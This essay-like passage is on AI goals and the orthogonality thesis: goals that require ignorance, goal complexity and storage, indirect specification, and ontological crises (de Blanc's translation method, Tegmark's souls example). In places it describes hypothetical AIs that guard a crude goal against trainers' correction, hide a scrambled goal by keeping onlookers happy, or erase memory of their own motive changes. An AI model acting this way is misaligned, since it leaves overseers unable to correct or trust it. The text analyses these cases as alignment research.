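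The more closely a fact is connected to the rest of what the agent thinks about, the more the agent must give up to stay ignorant of it. It can avoid learning how a novel ends and still learn all of physics. If it doesn't want to know when it will break down, it must avoid much of the engineering that applies to its own parts. If it doesn't want to know whether 91 is prime, it could find out just by multiplying 7 by 13 to work out the price of 13 items at 7 euros each.

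The agent also needs some way of recognising what to avoid. People are bad at avoiding a particular thought, because checking for it requires keeping it in mind. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner and colleagues (1987) told students not to think of a white bear for five minutes and to ring a bell whenever they did. On average, the students thought of it more than once a minute.

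A machine whose goal requires not knowing how a novel ends could use a separate filter to inspect everything before the rest of the machine sees it. If the planning part can't consult the filter, there is a reasonable sense in which the planner doesn't know the ending, even if the filter does. One could object that the filter is part of the machine, so the machine still knows the ending, but we could treat that knowledge like the treatise on ethics that sits unread on a machine's disk.

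The filter's deletions could still give the secret away. Suppose it deletes every sentence that reveals who the murderer is. The planner will notice that sentences about the butler keep disappearing and conclude that he did it. The filter reveals nothing only if it would have removed the same things whatever the answer was. It could do this by blocking everything about the novel, and then it wouldn't need information about the ending either. But it would also block a lot of harmless material, much as the database lost two million letters of DNA to hide one gene.

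### Goals that deliberate pursuit defeats

An agent may care about how it thinks or why it acts, as well as about what it knows. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed states that are "essentially by-products", which people can't bring about just by trying. Someone who tries hard to be spontaneous won't be, and someone who lies in bed trying to fall asleep will probably stay awake. Being more intelligent doesn't obviously help, and it may even hurt, since a better planner finds it harder to stop planning.

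There are often indirect ways, though. An insomniac can take a sleeping pill. The philosopher Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to go to Mass and behave like believers until belief came. Elster thought such a plan would also have to make the person forget they had decided to believe, because otherwise they would remember that their belief didn't rest on evidence.

A machine that can rewrite itself could carry out this kind of plan much more reliably. Suppose its goal is to help strangers with no thought of reward, but at present it always thinks of the reward. It can't achieve the goal just by helping a stranger today, because it would still be thinking of the reward. But it can write a new motive into its code, delete the old one, and erase its memory of why it made the change. From then on it helps strangers because it cares about them, and it can use high intelligence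 to work out how to help without undermining that motive.

Some goals prescribe bad reasoning, such as the goal of making every decision by tossing a coin. An agent that plans how to achieve this goal, or cleverly chooses which two options to toss for, is already making some decisions by reasoning. An agent that fully achieved the goal might still be able to plan, as a grandmaster who plays random moves for a bet still knows how to play chess, but it would never use that ability. Miller and colleagues think that nearly every agent would do better by becoming more rational, but they make an exception for agents whose final goal partly involves being irrational (and for agents that others would treat worse for being rational).

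It matters whether the rule covers every decision or just a few. A judge who disregards a confession because the police got it by force is also following a rule that may make her conclusion less accurate. She can still reason well about the other evidence and everything else in her life.

### The target that moves

Suppose Armstrong's agent with the Gödel-statement goal accepts a theory of arithmetic, $T_1$, and moves to a stronger theory each time it becomes more intelligent, first $T_2$, then $T_3$, and so on. Each theory is consistent and contains everything in the one before. The Gödel statement of $T_n$, written $G_n$, is equivalent to the claim that $T_n$ is consistent.

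At level *n*, the agent wants to prove $G_{n+1}$. It can't do so with the theory it has:

- $G_{n+1}$ is equivalent to the claim that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent.
- $T_{n+1}$ contains everything in $T_n$, so if $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, $T_n$ is too.
- A proof of $G_{n+1}$ within $T_n$ would therefore yield a proof within $T_n$ that $T_n$ is consistent, provided that $T_n$ can follow this reasoning.
- Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

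If the agent becomes more intelligent and moves to $T_{n+1}$, it may be able to prove $G_n$, but it no longer wants $G_n$. It now wants $G_{n+2}$, and the same argument applies.

Armstrong calls this motivation "mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence", but it can be read in two ways. In the first, the agent at level 1 wants to prove the particular statement $G_2$, and still wants to prove it after improving. It then only has to reach level 3, where it could have a theory strong enough to prove $G_2$, so this is an ordinary goal that intelligence helps it achieve.

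Alternatively, the agent might always want to prove the statement that belongs to the next level up. It will never succeed, but its goal stays the same because the same rule determines the target each time. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. That agent doesn't have to change its utility function when it learns whether the conjecture is true. The moving target seems to be another hopeless goal, like disproving *modus ponens*. Once the agent understood the proof above, it would see that improving itself wouldn't help, but it would also have no reason to make itself stupid.

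### Letting someone else do the thinking

An agent that wants to keep its own mind simple can still delegate its thinking to an intelligent outside system. Delegation doesn't help when the goal is to have certain motives, such as compassion, because an outside system can't have them on the agent's behalf.

Whether an agent stays ignorant of a forbidden fact depends on what the outside system returns. In the earlier bet, if the system finds out the state and tells the agent which way to bet, the agent learns the state from the advice. But the system could place the bet itself and hand over the winnings. Because it always wins, the agent gets 10 whichever state is true, and so gets the full benefit of the information without learning the state.

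Some fertility clinics have offered people at risk of Huntington's disease a way to avoid passing on the faulty gene without learning whether they carry it. The clinic creates embryos, tests them, and transfers only those without the gene, but doesn't tell the parent the results. To keep the secret, it may have to repeat the whole procedure for a later child even if it already knows that the parent doesn't carry the gene. If it finds no suitable embryo, it may have to consider a sham transfer, because telling the parent could reveal the result. Many doctors are understandably uneasy about this, but it shows that people can use information they have chosen not to learn, as long as what they see would be the same whatever the information was.

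### Acting as if one did not know

The opposite approach is for the agent to know the fact and not use it. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *"Indifference" Methods for Managing Agent Rewards*, describe ways to give an agent what they call effective disbelief, which means that it behaves as if some event could never happen. The simplest way is to give the agent a constant reward, *k*, if the event happens, whatever the agent has done. Its expected reward from an action *a* is then

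$$P(X)\,k + \big(1-P(X)\big)\,E[R\mid a,\ \text{not } X]$$

where *X* is the event and *R* is the agent's normal reward. If nothing the agent does affects the probability of *X*, the first part is the same for every action. The agent therefore picks whichever action is best if *X* doesn't happen. It may know perfectly well that *X* is likely, but its choices don't reflect this. If its actions do affect the probability of *X*, the method needs more care, because the agent might try to cause *X* to get the constant reward, or to prevent it.

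A related method would make an agent act as if it had never learned which state was true in the bet. Suppose it has seen evidence that makes the first state nine times as likely as the second. If it gives outcomes in the second state nine times as much weight, it will choose as it did when it thought the states equally likely. This doesn't work if it is certain that the first state is true, because multiplying the second state's zero probability by any number still gives zero. The designers would then have to make it keep its old probabilities and use those for this choice instead.

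Either way, the agent can expect only 5 from the bet even though it knows how to get 10. It has lost the whole value of the information without being ignorant. That is fine if ignorance mattered only because of how it affected the agent's behaviour. A judge who really can disregard a forced confession is as fair as one who never heard it. It is no use to someone who wants to be surprised by the end of a novel, since pretending to be surprised isn't the same. (Designers might also want an AI to disregard some of what it knows for the sake of safety, which raises further problems.)

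### Which of these goals are true exceptions

An intelligent agent that is free to change itself can't stably keep a goal that requires it to have low general intelligence soon. A goal that prescribes bad reasoning for every decision is at least as incompatible with intelligence, because an agent that acts on it has already stopped using its intelligence. Both are exceptions to the claim that goals and intelligence can stably coexist, but they are odd goals, and neither would stop the agent from leaving behind a highly intelligent machine.

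Armstrong's moving target isn't an exception on either reading, and goals about one's own motives usually aren't exceptions once an agent can rewrite itself. An agent with a goal not to know some fact can still plan very well about everything unrelated to that fact, unless the fact is as central as arithmetic.

But even a local limit on what an agent knows becomes harder to keep as the agent becomes more intelligent. A person can avoid finding out how a novel ends by not reading the last chapter. A superintelligence might guess the ending from the first chapter and the author's earlier books, so it would have to leave those unread too, or have them read by a part of itself that can't share what it learns with the rest.

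## Goals too complex for a mind to hold

Holding a complicated goal gets easier with more intelligence, unlike avoiding a forbidden fact, which gets harder. A bigger and faster mind has more room for the goal. A complicated goal can make three separate demands on an agent, which has to store the goal, check whether a given outcome would meet it, and find actions that lead to such an outcome.

Armstrong's goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe is too big to store, but his goal that takes twenty years to consult might take up little space. Suppose a machine's goal is to leave a chessboard in a position from which White can force a win. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a short program could check whether any position meets the goal by trying every line of play. But for most early positions, that program would have to run for longer than the universe has existed.

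Other goals are easy to store but hopeless to pursue, like making the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state zero. A participant in *Superintelligence 9* suggested the goal of computing at least 1,000 digits of Chaitin's constant, which is the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually stop. The constant can be defined in one sentence, but mathematicians have proved that any fixed set of axioms can establish only a limited number of its digits. Even if the agent were given the correct digits, it might be unable to confirm them. Armstrong allows that an agent can have a hopeless goal, so only the difficulty of storing and checking a goal might prevent an agent from having it.

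### Why most conceivable goals fit in no mind

Suppose that a goal simply divides possible outcomes into wanted and unwanted ones, and that outcomes differ in *n* yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether the cat is indoors. Two features give four outcomes. Each of the four can be wanted or unwanted, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible goals. In general, there are

$$2^n \text{ outcomes and } 2^{2^n} \text{ ways to divide them.}$$

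The simplest way to store a goal is a list with one bit for each outcome, which takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> bits if outcomes are described by *n* yes-or-no features. For a typical goal, no other method takes noticeably fewer bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than goals. Fewer than one goal in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the full list. With 20 features, the full list has about a million bits, so saving 10 makes little difference.

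| Features | Outcomes | Space for a typical goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 byte |
| 20 | about 1 million | 128 KiB |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 137 GB |
| 169 | about 7.5 × 10<sup>50</sup> | between five and six Earths |

The last row assumes that each of the Earth's roughly 1.3 × 10<sup>50</sup> atoms stores one bit. A long questionnaire can have 169 questions, so it doesn't take a very detailed picture of the world to reach Armstrong's five planets.

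A commenter on Armstrong's draft made a similar point about goals that rank all possible states of the world. There are uncountably many such rankings, meaning that even an infinite numbered list could not include them all. Any language has only countably many sentences, so it can describe almost none of these rankings.

If we count goals in this way, the orthogonality thesis is false for most of them, for any mind. But this shouldn't worry its defenders much, because a typical goal of this kind is unlike anything anyone has ever wanted. It favours or rejects each outcome as if by coin toss. For example, it might favour rain when the cat is indoors and the kettle is on, reject rain when the cat is indoors and the kettle is off, and show no pattern across other outcomes.

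Although a typical goal of this kind might take a planet's worth of storage to write down, it takes almost no effort to achieve. About half of all outcomes count as wanted, so an agent that could somehow look up which outcomes those are would need only about two tries. The hash goal, by contrast, can be stated in a few words, but nobody could achieve it.

### Goals with short descriptions

The goals that people name have patterns, which allow shorter descriptions. The usual measure of a goal's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of the goal. Suppose each outcome has 40 yes-or-no features and an agent wants it to rain, whatever else happens. A full list of which outcomes are wanted would take about 137 GB, but a program that marks an outcome as wanted if the rain feature is "yes" takes one line.

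A goal that very few outcomes satisfy also has a fairly short description. If outcomes differ in 20 yes-or-no features and an agent wants just 1,000 of the million or so possible outcomes, it can list those. Each takes 20 bits to identify, so the list needs at most 2.5 KB.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but only by a fixed amount, since one can always add a translator from one language to another. No method can compute it in general, so a goal that looks complex may have a short description that nobody has found. The goal of having the outcome's SHA-512 hash end in a 0, for instance, would look random to anyone who didn't know the rule. The measure also doesn't include running time, so the chess goal counts as simple. Armstrong's restriction to goals "of feasible complexity" therefore has to cover time as well as length.

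Whether a goal is too complex for a mind to hold also depends on what the mind already knows. A program that had to define a paperclip from scratch, in terms of particles, would be rather long, but a machine that can already recognise paperclips only needs a pointer to that concept.

When we say what somebody wants, we are usually simplifying. A participant in *Superintelligence 9* proposed that X is an agent's "approximate goal" if saying that the agent maximises X is much simpler than a true description of the agent and introduces little error. For example, "She wants to win the election" predicts most of what a candidate does, but leaves out that there are lies she wouldn't tell to win.

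### Upscalability

The commenter who counted the rankings also proposed the Upscalability thesis, that a much more intelligent agent can have any goal that a less intelligent one can. The argument is simple as far as the goal's size is concerned. If a machine keeps its goal in a 1 MB file, its owners can add memory, faster processors and better planning software without changing the file. The counting argument doesn't affect the thesis, because if a goal is too large for any mind, there is no first agent to scale up.

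Although some goals are too complex for a simple mind, high intelligence doesn't rule out simple goals. Another participant in *Superintelligence 9* pointed out that humans can have goals that a cow can't conceive of, and inferred that a superintelligence would probably have goals that we can't fathom. But being able to hold a complex goal doesn't give a mind a reason to adopt it. As somebody replied, a mind as intelligent as a human's could care only about food and sex for their own sake. Its *instrumental* goals would become complicated as it thought of more elaborate ways to get them.

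Most goals that require ignorance are also compatible with upscalability, which concerns whether an agent can have a goal, not whether it can achieve it. A brilliant reader can want not to know how a novel ends as much as a dull one can, even if the brilliant reader is more likely to guess. Goals defined in terms that a better reasoner would abandon are harder to reconcile with upscalability. If an agent wants to please a spirit and a much more intelligent agent knows that the spirit doesn't exist, it isn't obvious what it would mean for the second agent to share that goal.

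The thesis leaves open how long the cleverer agent would keep the goal. Another commenter on the draft suggested that a goal might be possible for an efficient agent but unstable, so that the slightest accidental change would make the agent drift towards the right goals. People could then create a dangerous AI only on purpose. This suggestion is compatible with Upscalability, but the commenter gave no reason why the agent should drift towards the right goals rather than any others.

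### Wanting whatever is in the envelope

A mind with too little memory to store a goal in full might instead store an indirect specification, which points to something that determines the goal. In his comments on Arbital, Christiano gives the example of an agent that wants whatever is written in a certain envelope. The agent could remember that short description even if the contents were far too long for it to memorise.

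This works only if the agent can find the envelope and read it. Suppose the envelope contains the full 137 GB list for 40 features, and the agent has 1 MB of memory. The agent can't load the list, but if the entries are in order, it can look up whether outcomes are wanted one at a time, and so check its goal without storing it. However, if the envelope is ten light years away, each lookup takes twenty years there and back, which is as long as Armstrong's agent needs to consult its goal.

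The agent also has to understand what it reads. A thermostat couldn't understand a treatise on justice in an envelope. It couldn't even represent the envelope, since it would need the concepts of a container, a location and writing. Christiano notes that even a simple pointer may take more space than the simplest direct goals, in which case an agent that uses the pointer still loses some efficiency.

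The exact wording of the pointer also matters. If an agent wants to follow whatever instructions the envelope contains *at the time*, it can make its goal easy to achieve by swapping the paper for a blank sheet. An agent that wants to follow the instructions that were there when the envelope was sealed gains nothing from a swap and has a reason to guard the original. Before opening the envelope, it can still do useful things like gathering resources and learning to read better.

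Indirect specification therefore means that fewer goals are too complex to hold, especially for agents that are already fairly capable. The agent doesn't have to remember the whole goal, but it must be able to access and understand the goal's content, which weak minds also can't do.

### When it pays to forget part of a goal

An agent may discard parts of a goal even if its mind can hold all of it. One reason Bostrom gives for an agent to change its own goal is to free the storage used by parts that will rarely matter.

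A machine that looks after a lighthouse might have a goal with a clause on how to treat circus animals that a shipwreck washes ashore. Suppose the machine estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance of this happening in any year, and following the clause would then be worth 500 units to it. The clause has an expected value of 0.005 units a year. If keeping it reduces the value the machine gets elsewhere by 0.01 units a year, the machine does better, by its current standards, to delete it.

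If memory takes a tenth of the resources, storing the clause uses only 0.001 a year and the machine should keep it. It could also copy the clause to a slow archive that uses few resources and look it up if a circus ship ever sinks, in effect making an envelope for itself. Both options are more available to advanced agents, so this pressure should mostly affect small ones.

A mistake about the odds is harder to correct. Suppose the real chance was 1 in 1,000, so the clause was worth 0.5 a year, or 50 times what the machine gave up to keep it. Once the machine has deleted the clause, it no longer cares about the animals, so it has no reason of its own to restore the clause when they come ashore. Goal-content integrity now protects the shorter goal. More intelligence could have helped the animals only before the deletion, by improving the machine's estimate of the odds.

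### How far down the goal has to reach

Christiano describes a disadvantage of complex goals that doesn't go away so easily as minds get larger. A big system consists of many smaller parts, and he suggests that at some level of organisation, a part's behaviour has to reflect something about the system's goal. If so, one can't direct generic behaviour at that level towards any goal one likes, and a system with a more complex goal would have to do at least slightly more work.

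He imagines a system that devotes 0.0000001% of its storage or internal communication, or one billionth, to the content of its goal. At that rate, a part of the system needs a petabyte of storage to hold a 1 MB goal but only a terabyte to hold a 1 KB goal, so the simpler goal can guide behaviour on a scale a thousand times smaller.

A defender of the strong form of orthogonality can reply that most parts of a mind can work without access to the goal. Somebody designing bolts for a probe only needs to know how strong and how light they should be, which doesn't depend on whether the probe will collect matter for paperclips or for hospitals. A higher-level planner can turn the goal into instructions and send each part only the ones it needs.

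The reply holds as long as the instructions include everything that matters. Suppose they don't mention rivers, and the bolt designer picks a coating that poisons one. This doesn't matter if the system wants only paperclips, but if it wants people to flourish, the planner should have warned against this and every other harm a bolt might do. The overhead therefore falls mainly on goals with many side conditions. Nobody has shown how large it is, and Christiano presents it as one of several ways orthogonality might fail, not as his main expectation.

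One commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* thought a system is easiest to align with goals close to what it already does. A game-playing agent would be easy to align with seeking power and hard to align with banter, and the reverse would be true of a chat agent. The commenter expected alignment to get harder if developers moved from chat systems to systems trained to plan over long periods.

### How complex human values are

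Arbital's *Complexity of value* presents Yudkowsky's claim that the things we want AIs to want are complicated "in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense", so any simple goal proposed as all we need to program is almost certainly wrong. This claim goes beyond orthogonality, because paperclip maximisers could be possible even if the right goal were scarcely longer than the goal of making diamonds. In that case, a nice AI might not be especially hard to build. Bostrom similarly expects an AI with a simple goal like counting sand to be easier to create than one with human-like values.

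The complexity of human values gives us no reason to think that a superintelligence couldn't hold them. However complex a person's values are, they fit in a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms. The brains of all 8 billion people together weigh about 11 million tonnes, far less than a planet. Armstrong argues that people who could build a human-level AI could build one with any goal that a human has ever had.

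It is less clear how short a description of human values could be. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so the recipe for whatever values people inherit through it is at most about 750 MB. People's values also depend on their upbringing and culture, which the genome doesn't contain. Still, a fairly short recipe for learning, combined with a lot of experience, could produce a complicated set of values.

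Yudkowsky says only that there is no simple and "non-meta" solution, which leaves room for indirect specification. A goal like "do what these people would want if they understood the situation" fits in one sentence, but only for a mind that already has a good model of people. A superintelligence that had to predict human resistance to its plans would have such a model. A much weaker machine could store the sentence but couldn't work out what it meant.

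### Whether a crude substitute could become permanent

Strong minds may develop from weak ones, so a weak mind's limits could still matter after it has outgrown them. Suppose people want 1,000 of the million or so possible outcomes in a world with 20 yes-or-no features. Even with the best possible coding, a typical list of those outcomes takes about 1.4 KB. A learner with only 1 KB to spare for its goal can't hold the list, so training might leave it with a rule that only approximates the list.

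A rule that accepts everything people want and rejects 99% of the rest can, in principle, fit in 1 KB. But the rule still wrongly accepts about 10,500 outcomes. If the learner brings about an outcome just because the rule accepts it, there is only about a 9% chance that people want it.

Now suppose the learner grows until it has gigabytes of spare memory. It could easily store the correct list, and it may know exactly where the list differs from its rule. But if the rule has become its final goal, it will judge the list by the rule and refuse to adopt it, so its goal would still be the result of its earlier memory limit.

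This can happen only if the learner becomes able to protect its goal before training has corrected it. A very weak learner can't do that, so its trainers could keep correcting the rule as its memory grew. The danger comes from a system that gets good at planning while its rule is still crude. The learner must also treat the rule as the goal itself. If its goal is instead to do whatever its trainers want, the rule is only its best guess at what that is, and it will readily accept the list.

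Evolution offers a partial precedent. Early animals had no concept of a descendant, so they evolved simpler desires, for things like sugar and sex. People still have those desires, even after learning why they evolved. The precedent is only partial because a company can correct a mistake in an AI's training in an afternoon, whereas evolution takes thousands of generations.

Researchers could test the idea more directly by training small models on a goal too detailed for them to represent, then enlarging the same models and continuing the training. If the enlarged models kept the crude rule more often than models that had been large from the start, their early limit would still be affecting them. That effect could be inertia, which more training would overcome. To find out whether the models were protecting the rule, researchers would have to give them a chance to avoid the correction and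 see whether they took it.

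## Goals whose terms a better theory abandons

A mind that overcomes its early limits may also abandon the theory its goal depends on. Suppose an eighteenth-century machine wanted every house to contain plenty of caloric, the fluid that many scientists then identified with heat. It might store and consult this goal easily. But once it learned that heat is the motion of particles and that caloric doesn't exist, it would have to work out what, if anything, it still wanted.

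This predicament is usually called an ontological crisis, a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The agent's goal isn't well defined in its new ontology, so the agent can't plan how to achieve the goal until it has dealt with the problem.

### What kind of mistake the goal rests on

A goal can depend on a mistake in at least three ways:

- **It may rest on a false belief.** A mother wants a charm because she thinks it will cure her child. When she learns that it won't, she stops wanting the charm, but her final goal is the same as before.
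- **It may be about something that doesn't exist.** Someone might want to save souls, or to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. We know roughly what success would look like, but the world contains nothing of the kind.
- **Its concept may be incoherent.** Someone wants their village to have a resident barber who shaves all the villagers who don't shave themselves, and nobody else. If he shaves himself, he mustn't, and if he doesn't, he must. No possible village has such a barber.

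The mother's case is Hume's fruit again and causes no crisis. The other two can, because what disappears may be the final goal itself.

A thing can exist without being fundamental. Socks aren't among the basic entities of physics, but they exist, because a sock is threads in a certain arrangement. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) thought that a goal about something unreal is far harder to handle than a goal about something that merely isn't fundamental. If a thing is real, one can in principle restate a goal about it in more basic terms.

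### Tegmark's physics challenge

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks ontological crises threaten the whole idea of giving a superintelligence a lasting goal. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he points out that an AI has reasons both to keep its goal and to improve its model of the world, and that these can conflict. He imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance, but then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. He suspects that a goal like maximising the meaningfulness of human life could fail in the same way.

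Tegmark traces words like "good", "happy" and "meaningful" to evolution, which gave people preferences that helped their ancestors reproduce. He sees no guarantee that a superintelligence could define such words rigorously. A fully defined goal would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, but physics may not have an end of time. Most possible arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, so nobody has experience judging how good they are.

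He concludes that the only goals we could program today that are sure to stay well defined concern only physical quantities, such as energy or entropy. His candidates include the share of matter in the form of an organism such as humans or *E. coli*, and the computing capacity of the universe. None of them seems worth maximising. Humans aren't the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with such a goal could probably do better by getting rid of them.

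I think the soul example works, but the conclusion requires more precision than an agent needs. A robot can recognise chairs and build good ones without being able to specify which arrangements of particles are chairs.

The guarantee for physical quantities is also too strong. Caloric was once considered a physical quantity, and de Blanc's own example of a crisis involves temperature. A machine that knows only classical physics might define temperature by the movement of atoms, then adopt a quantum theory in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined.

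Tegmark also thinks an AI that understood itself might find its programmed goal as banal as people find spreading their genes. But people never had the goal of spreading their genes, so the comparison better fits an AI that never acquired the goal its programmers intended.

Häggström seems right to call Tegmark's argument "far from conclusive", because it shows that a goal can lose its subject matter but not what the agent would do next.

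### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent can avoid the problem if its goal concerns only its own inputs, like AIXI's reward signal, because the inputs stay the same whatever theory the agent adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world and the signal is only a proxy for it, so he proposes translating the goal instead.

His method applies to models with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces an observation. The agent's utilities belong to the states of its old model, and it now needs utilities for the states of its new one. The method goes like this:

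1. For each model, write a table for every action that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Write another table of what the agent would observe in each state.
2. Choose a map, φ, from new states to old ones. It can be uncertain, so that a new state counts as 70% one old state and 30% another. Choose a second map, φ<sup>−1</sup>, from old states to new ones. (It need not be an exact inverse, despite the name.)
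3. Test the maps. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly. Do the same in the other direction, and check that the observations match too.
4. Adjust both maps until the total mismatch is as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to.

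If *T*<sub>0</sub> and *T*<sub>1</sub> are the old and new tables for some action, the test asks for

$$\varphi^{-1}\,T_0\,\varphi \approx T_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi\,T_1\,\varphi^{-1} \approx T_0$$

De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. When a model assigns an outcome probability 1 and the translated prediction assigns it probability *q*, the mismatch is ln(1/*q*), which is zero if *q* is 1 and infinite if *q* is 0.

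He tried the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A program started with random maps between the old and new squares and gradually improved them. The best map from ten runs matched each end with the corresponding end, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third. With this map, the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which is the desired result.

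We can work out by hand why the middle square splits. Let *a* be the share of it that counts as old square 2; the rest counts as old square 3. Suppose old square 2 translates back to new square 2 with probability 0.7, and old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.7. In each case, the remaining probability of 0.3 goes to the middle square.

Stepping left from the middle takes the agent to new square 2. The old model predicts this only if the middle counts as old square 3, since a step left from old square 2 leads to the end of the corridor. The correct outcome therefore gets probability 0.7(1 − *a*). By the same reasoning, the correct outcome of a step right gets probability 0.7*a*.

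| Share *a* | Correct, stepping left | Correct, stepping right | De Blanc's mismatch | Total probability of wrong squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 3.12 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | infinite | 1.30 |

De Blanc's measure favours an equal split. But if we simply add up the probability that the translation gives to the wrong squares, as in the last column, every split is equally good. (The comparisons in the other direction give the same result.)

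The split makes no difference to an agent that wants to be at the right-hand end, but it can matter to one that wants to be on old square 2. Suppose being there is worth 1 unit, and a leaking roof makes new square 2 worse by 0.6. New square 2 is then worth 0.4, and the middle is worth *a*. With an equal split, *a* is 0.5, so the agent moves to the middle. If *a* were 0.3, it would stay on new square 2. The agent's original goal gives no reason to prefer one way of measuring mismatch to another, so where the agent stands depends on an arbitrary choice between them.

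One commenter in an online discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which gives different results depending on which set of probabilities one treats as true. Another thought it "highly premature" to look for algorithms when so many hard philosophical problems remained. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. His program also found several maps that no small change would improve, so the answer can depend on where the search begins.

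The same method gives a strange result for souls. Suppose that in the old model, each person is either saved, which is worth 1, or lost, which is worth 0, and that the two look exactly alike. Preaching saves a lost person, and waiting changes nothing. The new model has just one state, a person without a soul, and the map has to assign some share *p* of that state to "saved".

The old model makes four predictions. Preaching leaves anyone saved, whichever state they started in, and waiting leaves the saved saved and the lost lost. Through the new model, three of these outcomes get probability *p* and one gets 1 − *p*. The total mismatch is

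$$3\ln\frac{1}{p} + \ln\frac{1}{1-p}$$

which is smallest when *p* is 3/4. Every person is now worth 0.75 whatever the machine does, so it has no more reason to preach than to wait. If it adds up its score over everyone, though, it still has a reason to increase the population. And if the old model had included baptism as a second way of saving people, each person would be worth 5/6 instead, which has nothing to do with why anyone wanted to save souls.

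### Four possible outcomes

Translation is only one of the things that could happen to a goal when its terms fail:

| Outcome | What a machine that wanted to save souls does |
|---|---|
| The goal goes silent | It ranks all actions equally as far as souls are concerned |
| Translation | It uses a rule to score the states of its new model |
| The old ontology stays | It goes on assuming that souls exist, and looks for ways to save them |
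| Rescue | It asks what was good about saving souls, and pursues that |

Wei Dai describes a robot whose goal abruptly stops working. The robot collects loose change around its owner's house, and its model of the world consists of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so the program crashes when the function receives particles instead.

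Armstrong has ranked ontological crises by how dangerous they would be. An AI that could no longer understand the world would be harmless, but he thinks this very unlikely, since the AI's own observations and deductions would probably have caused the crisis. If its goal were so scrambled that nothing it did made any difference, the danger would be low. If the goal were scrambled but still achievable, the AI might seek power for some alien purpose, though people might notice how odd it had become. He thinks the worst case is an AI whose new goal looks like the old one plus a lot of noise, because people would find the change hard to detect. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong also warns that a change could go unnoticed until something went wrong.

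Commenters on Armstrong's ranking doubted that the supposedly safer cases were safe. One pointed out that any AI as clever as a person would see the advantage of keeping onlookers happy, so people might not notice even a thoroughly scrambled goal. Another expected parts of the AI to keep working after its main goal no longer guided it. A component that managed its memory, for instance, might end up running the whole system. On this view, the AI would shut down quietly only if its designers had arranged for it to do so.

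An agent can also avoid the crisis by never adopting the new theory. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical version of AIXI that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. Its goal is to make diamonds, which it identifies as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the images from the agent's camera. Its goal still applies to the universe it believes is outside the simulation, so it tries to make diamonds there instead of the diamonds its designers intended.

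Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* instead recommends, as a default, that if something we value turns out to consist of parts, we should feel about those parts, in that arrangement, as we did about the whole. Suppose people valued warmth in the world for its own sake, then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because physics contains no basic property of warmth, but the recommended response is to accept that warmth consists of moving particles and go on valuing it.

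Rescuing a value sometimes means going back to the feelings that led to it. People who had come to value caloric can return to the feelings about warmth that made them care about it, rather than look for whatever most resembles it, such as electricity. Similarly, someone who thought that goodness was whatever God commands, and then stopped believing in God, can return to the moral feelings they had before adopting that theory.

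Arbital admits that consistency alone doesn't require any of this. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is consistent, and so is one that values the motion of particles. The argument is addressed to people who are still confused and haven't become either kind of agent. It may not persuade an AI whose programmers wrote "save souls" directly into its code, because that AI has no earlier feelings to go back to. It could ask its programmers what they had wanted, but only if it cared about the answer and could still identify "programmers" in its new model of the world.

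### A one-in-a-million chance of souls

A careful reasoner rarely becomes completely certain that something doesn't exist, so an abandoned theory can keep a little influence. Suppose an agent gives souls a one-in-a-million chance of existing. If they do exist, action A will save 1,000 of them and action B will save 10. Counting each saved soul as one unit, the expected values are

$$A: 10^{-6}\times 1000 = 0.001 \qquad\qquad B: 10^{-6}\times 10 = 0.00001$$

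If the actions are otherwise equal, the agent chooses A. It behaves just like a believer, although it is almost sure that there are no souls.

Now suppose the agent has a second goal, under which B is worth 1 unit. B's total rises to 1.00001, against 0.001 for A, so the agent chooses B. The soul goal no longer affects the choice. It would do so only if the second goal favoured B by less than 0.00099 units. An agent with several goals can therefore stop acting on one of them without deleting it.

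This depends on the stakes. If A could save 8 billion souls, it would be worth 8,000 units and the agent would choose it. If further evidence cut the chance that souls exist to one in a trillion, A would be worth only 0.008 units and the agent would go back to B. If the agent ranked souls strictly above everything else, the second goal could never outweigh them, however unlikely it became that souls exist.

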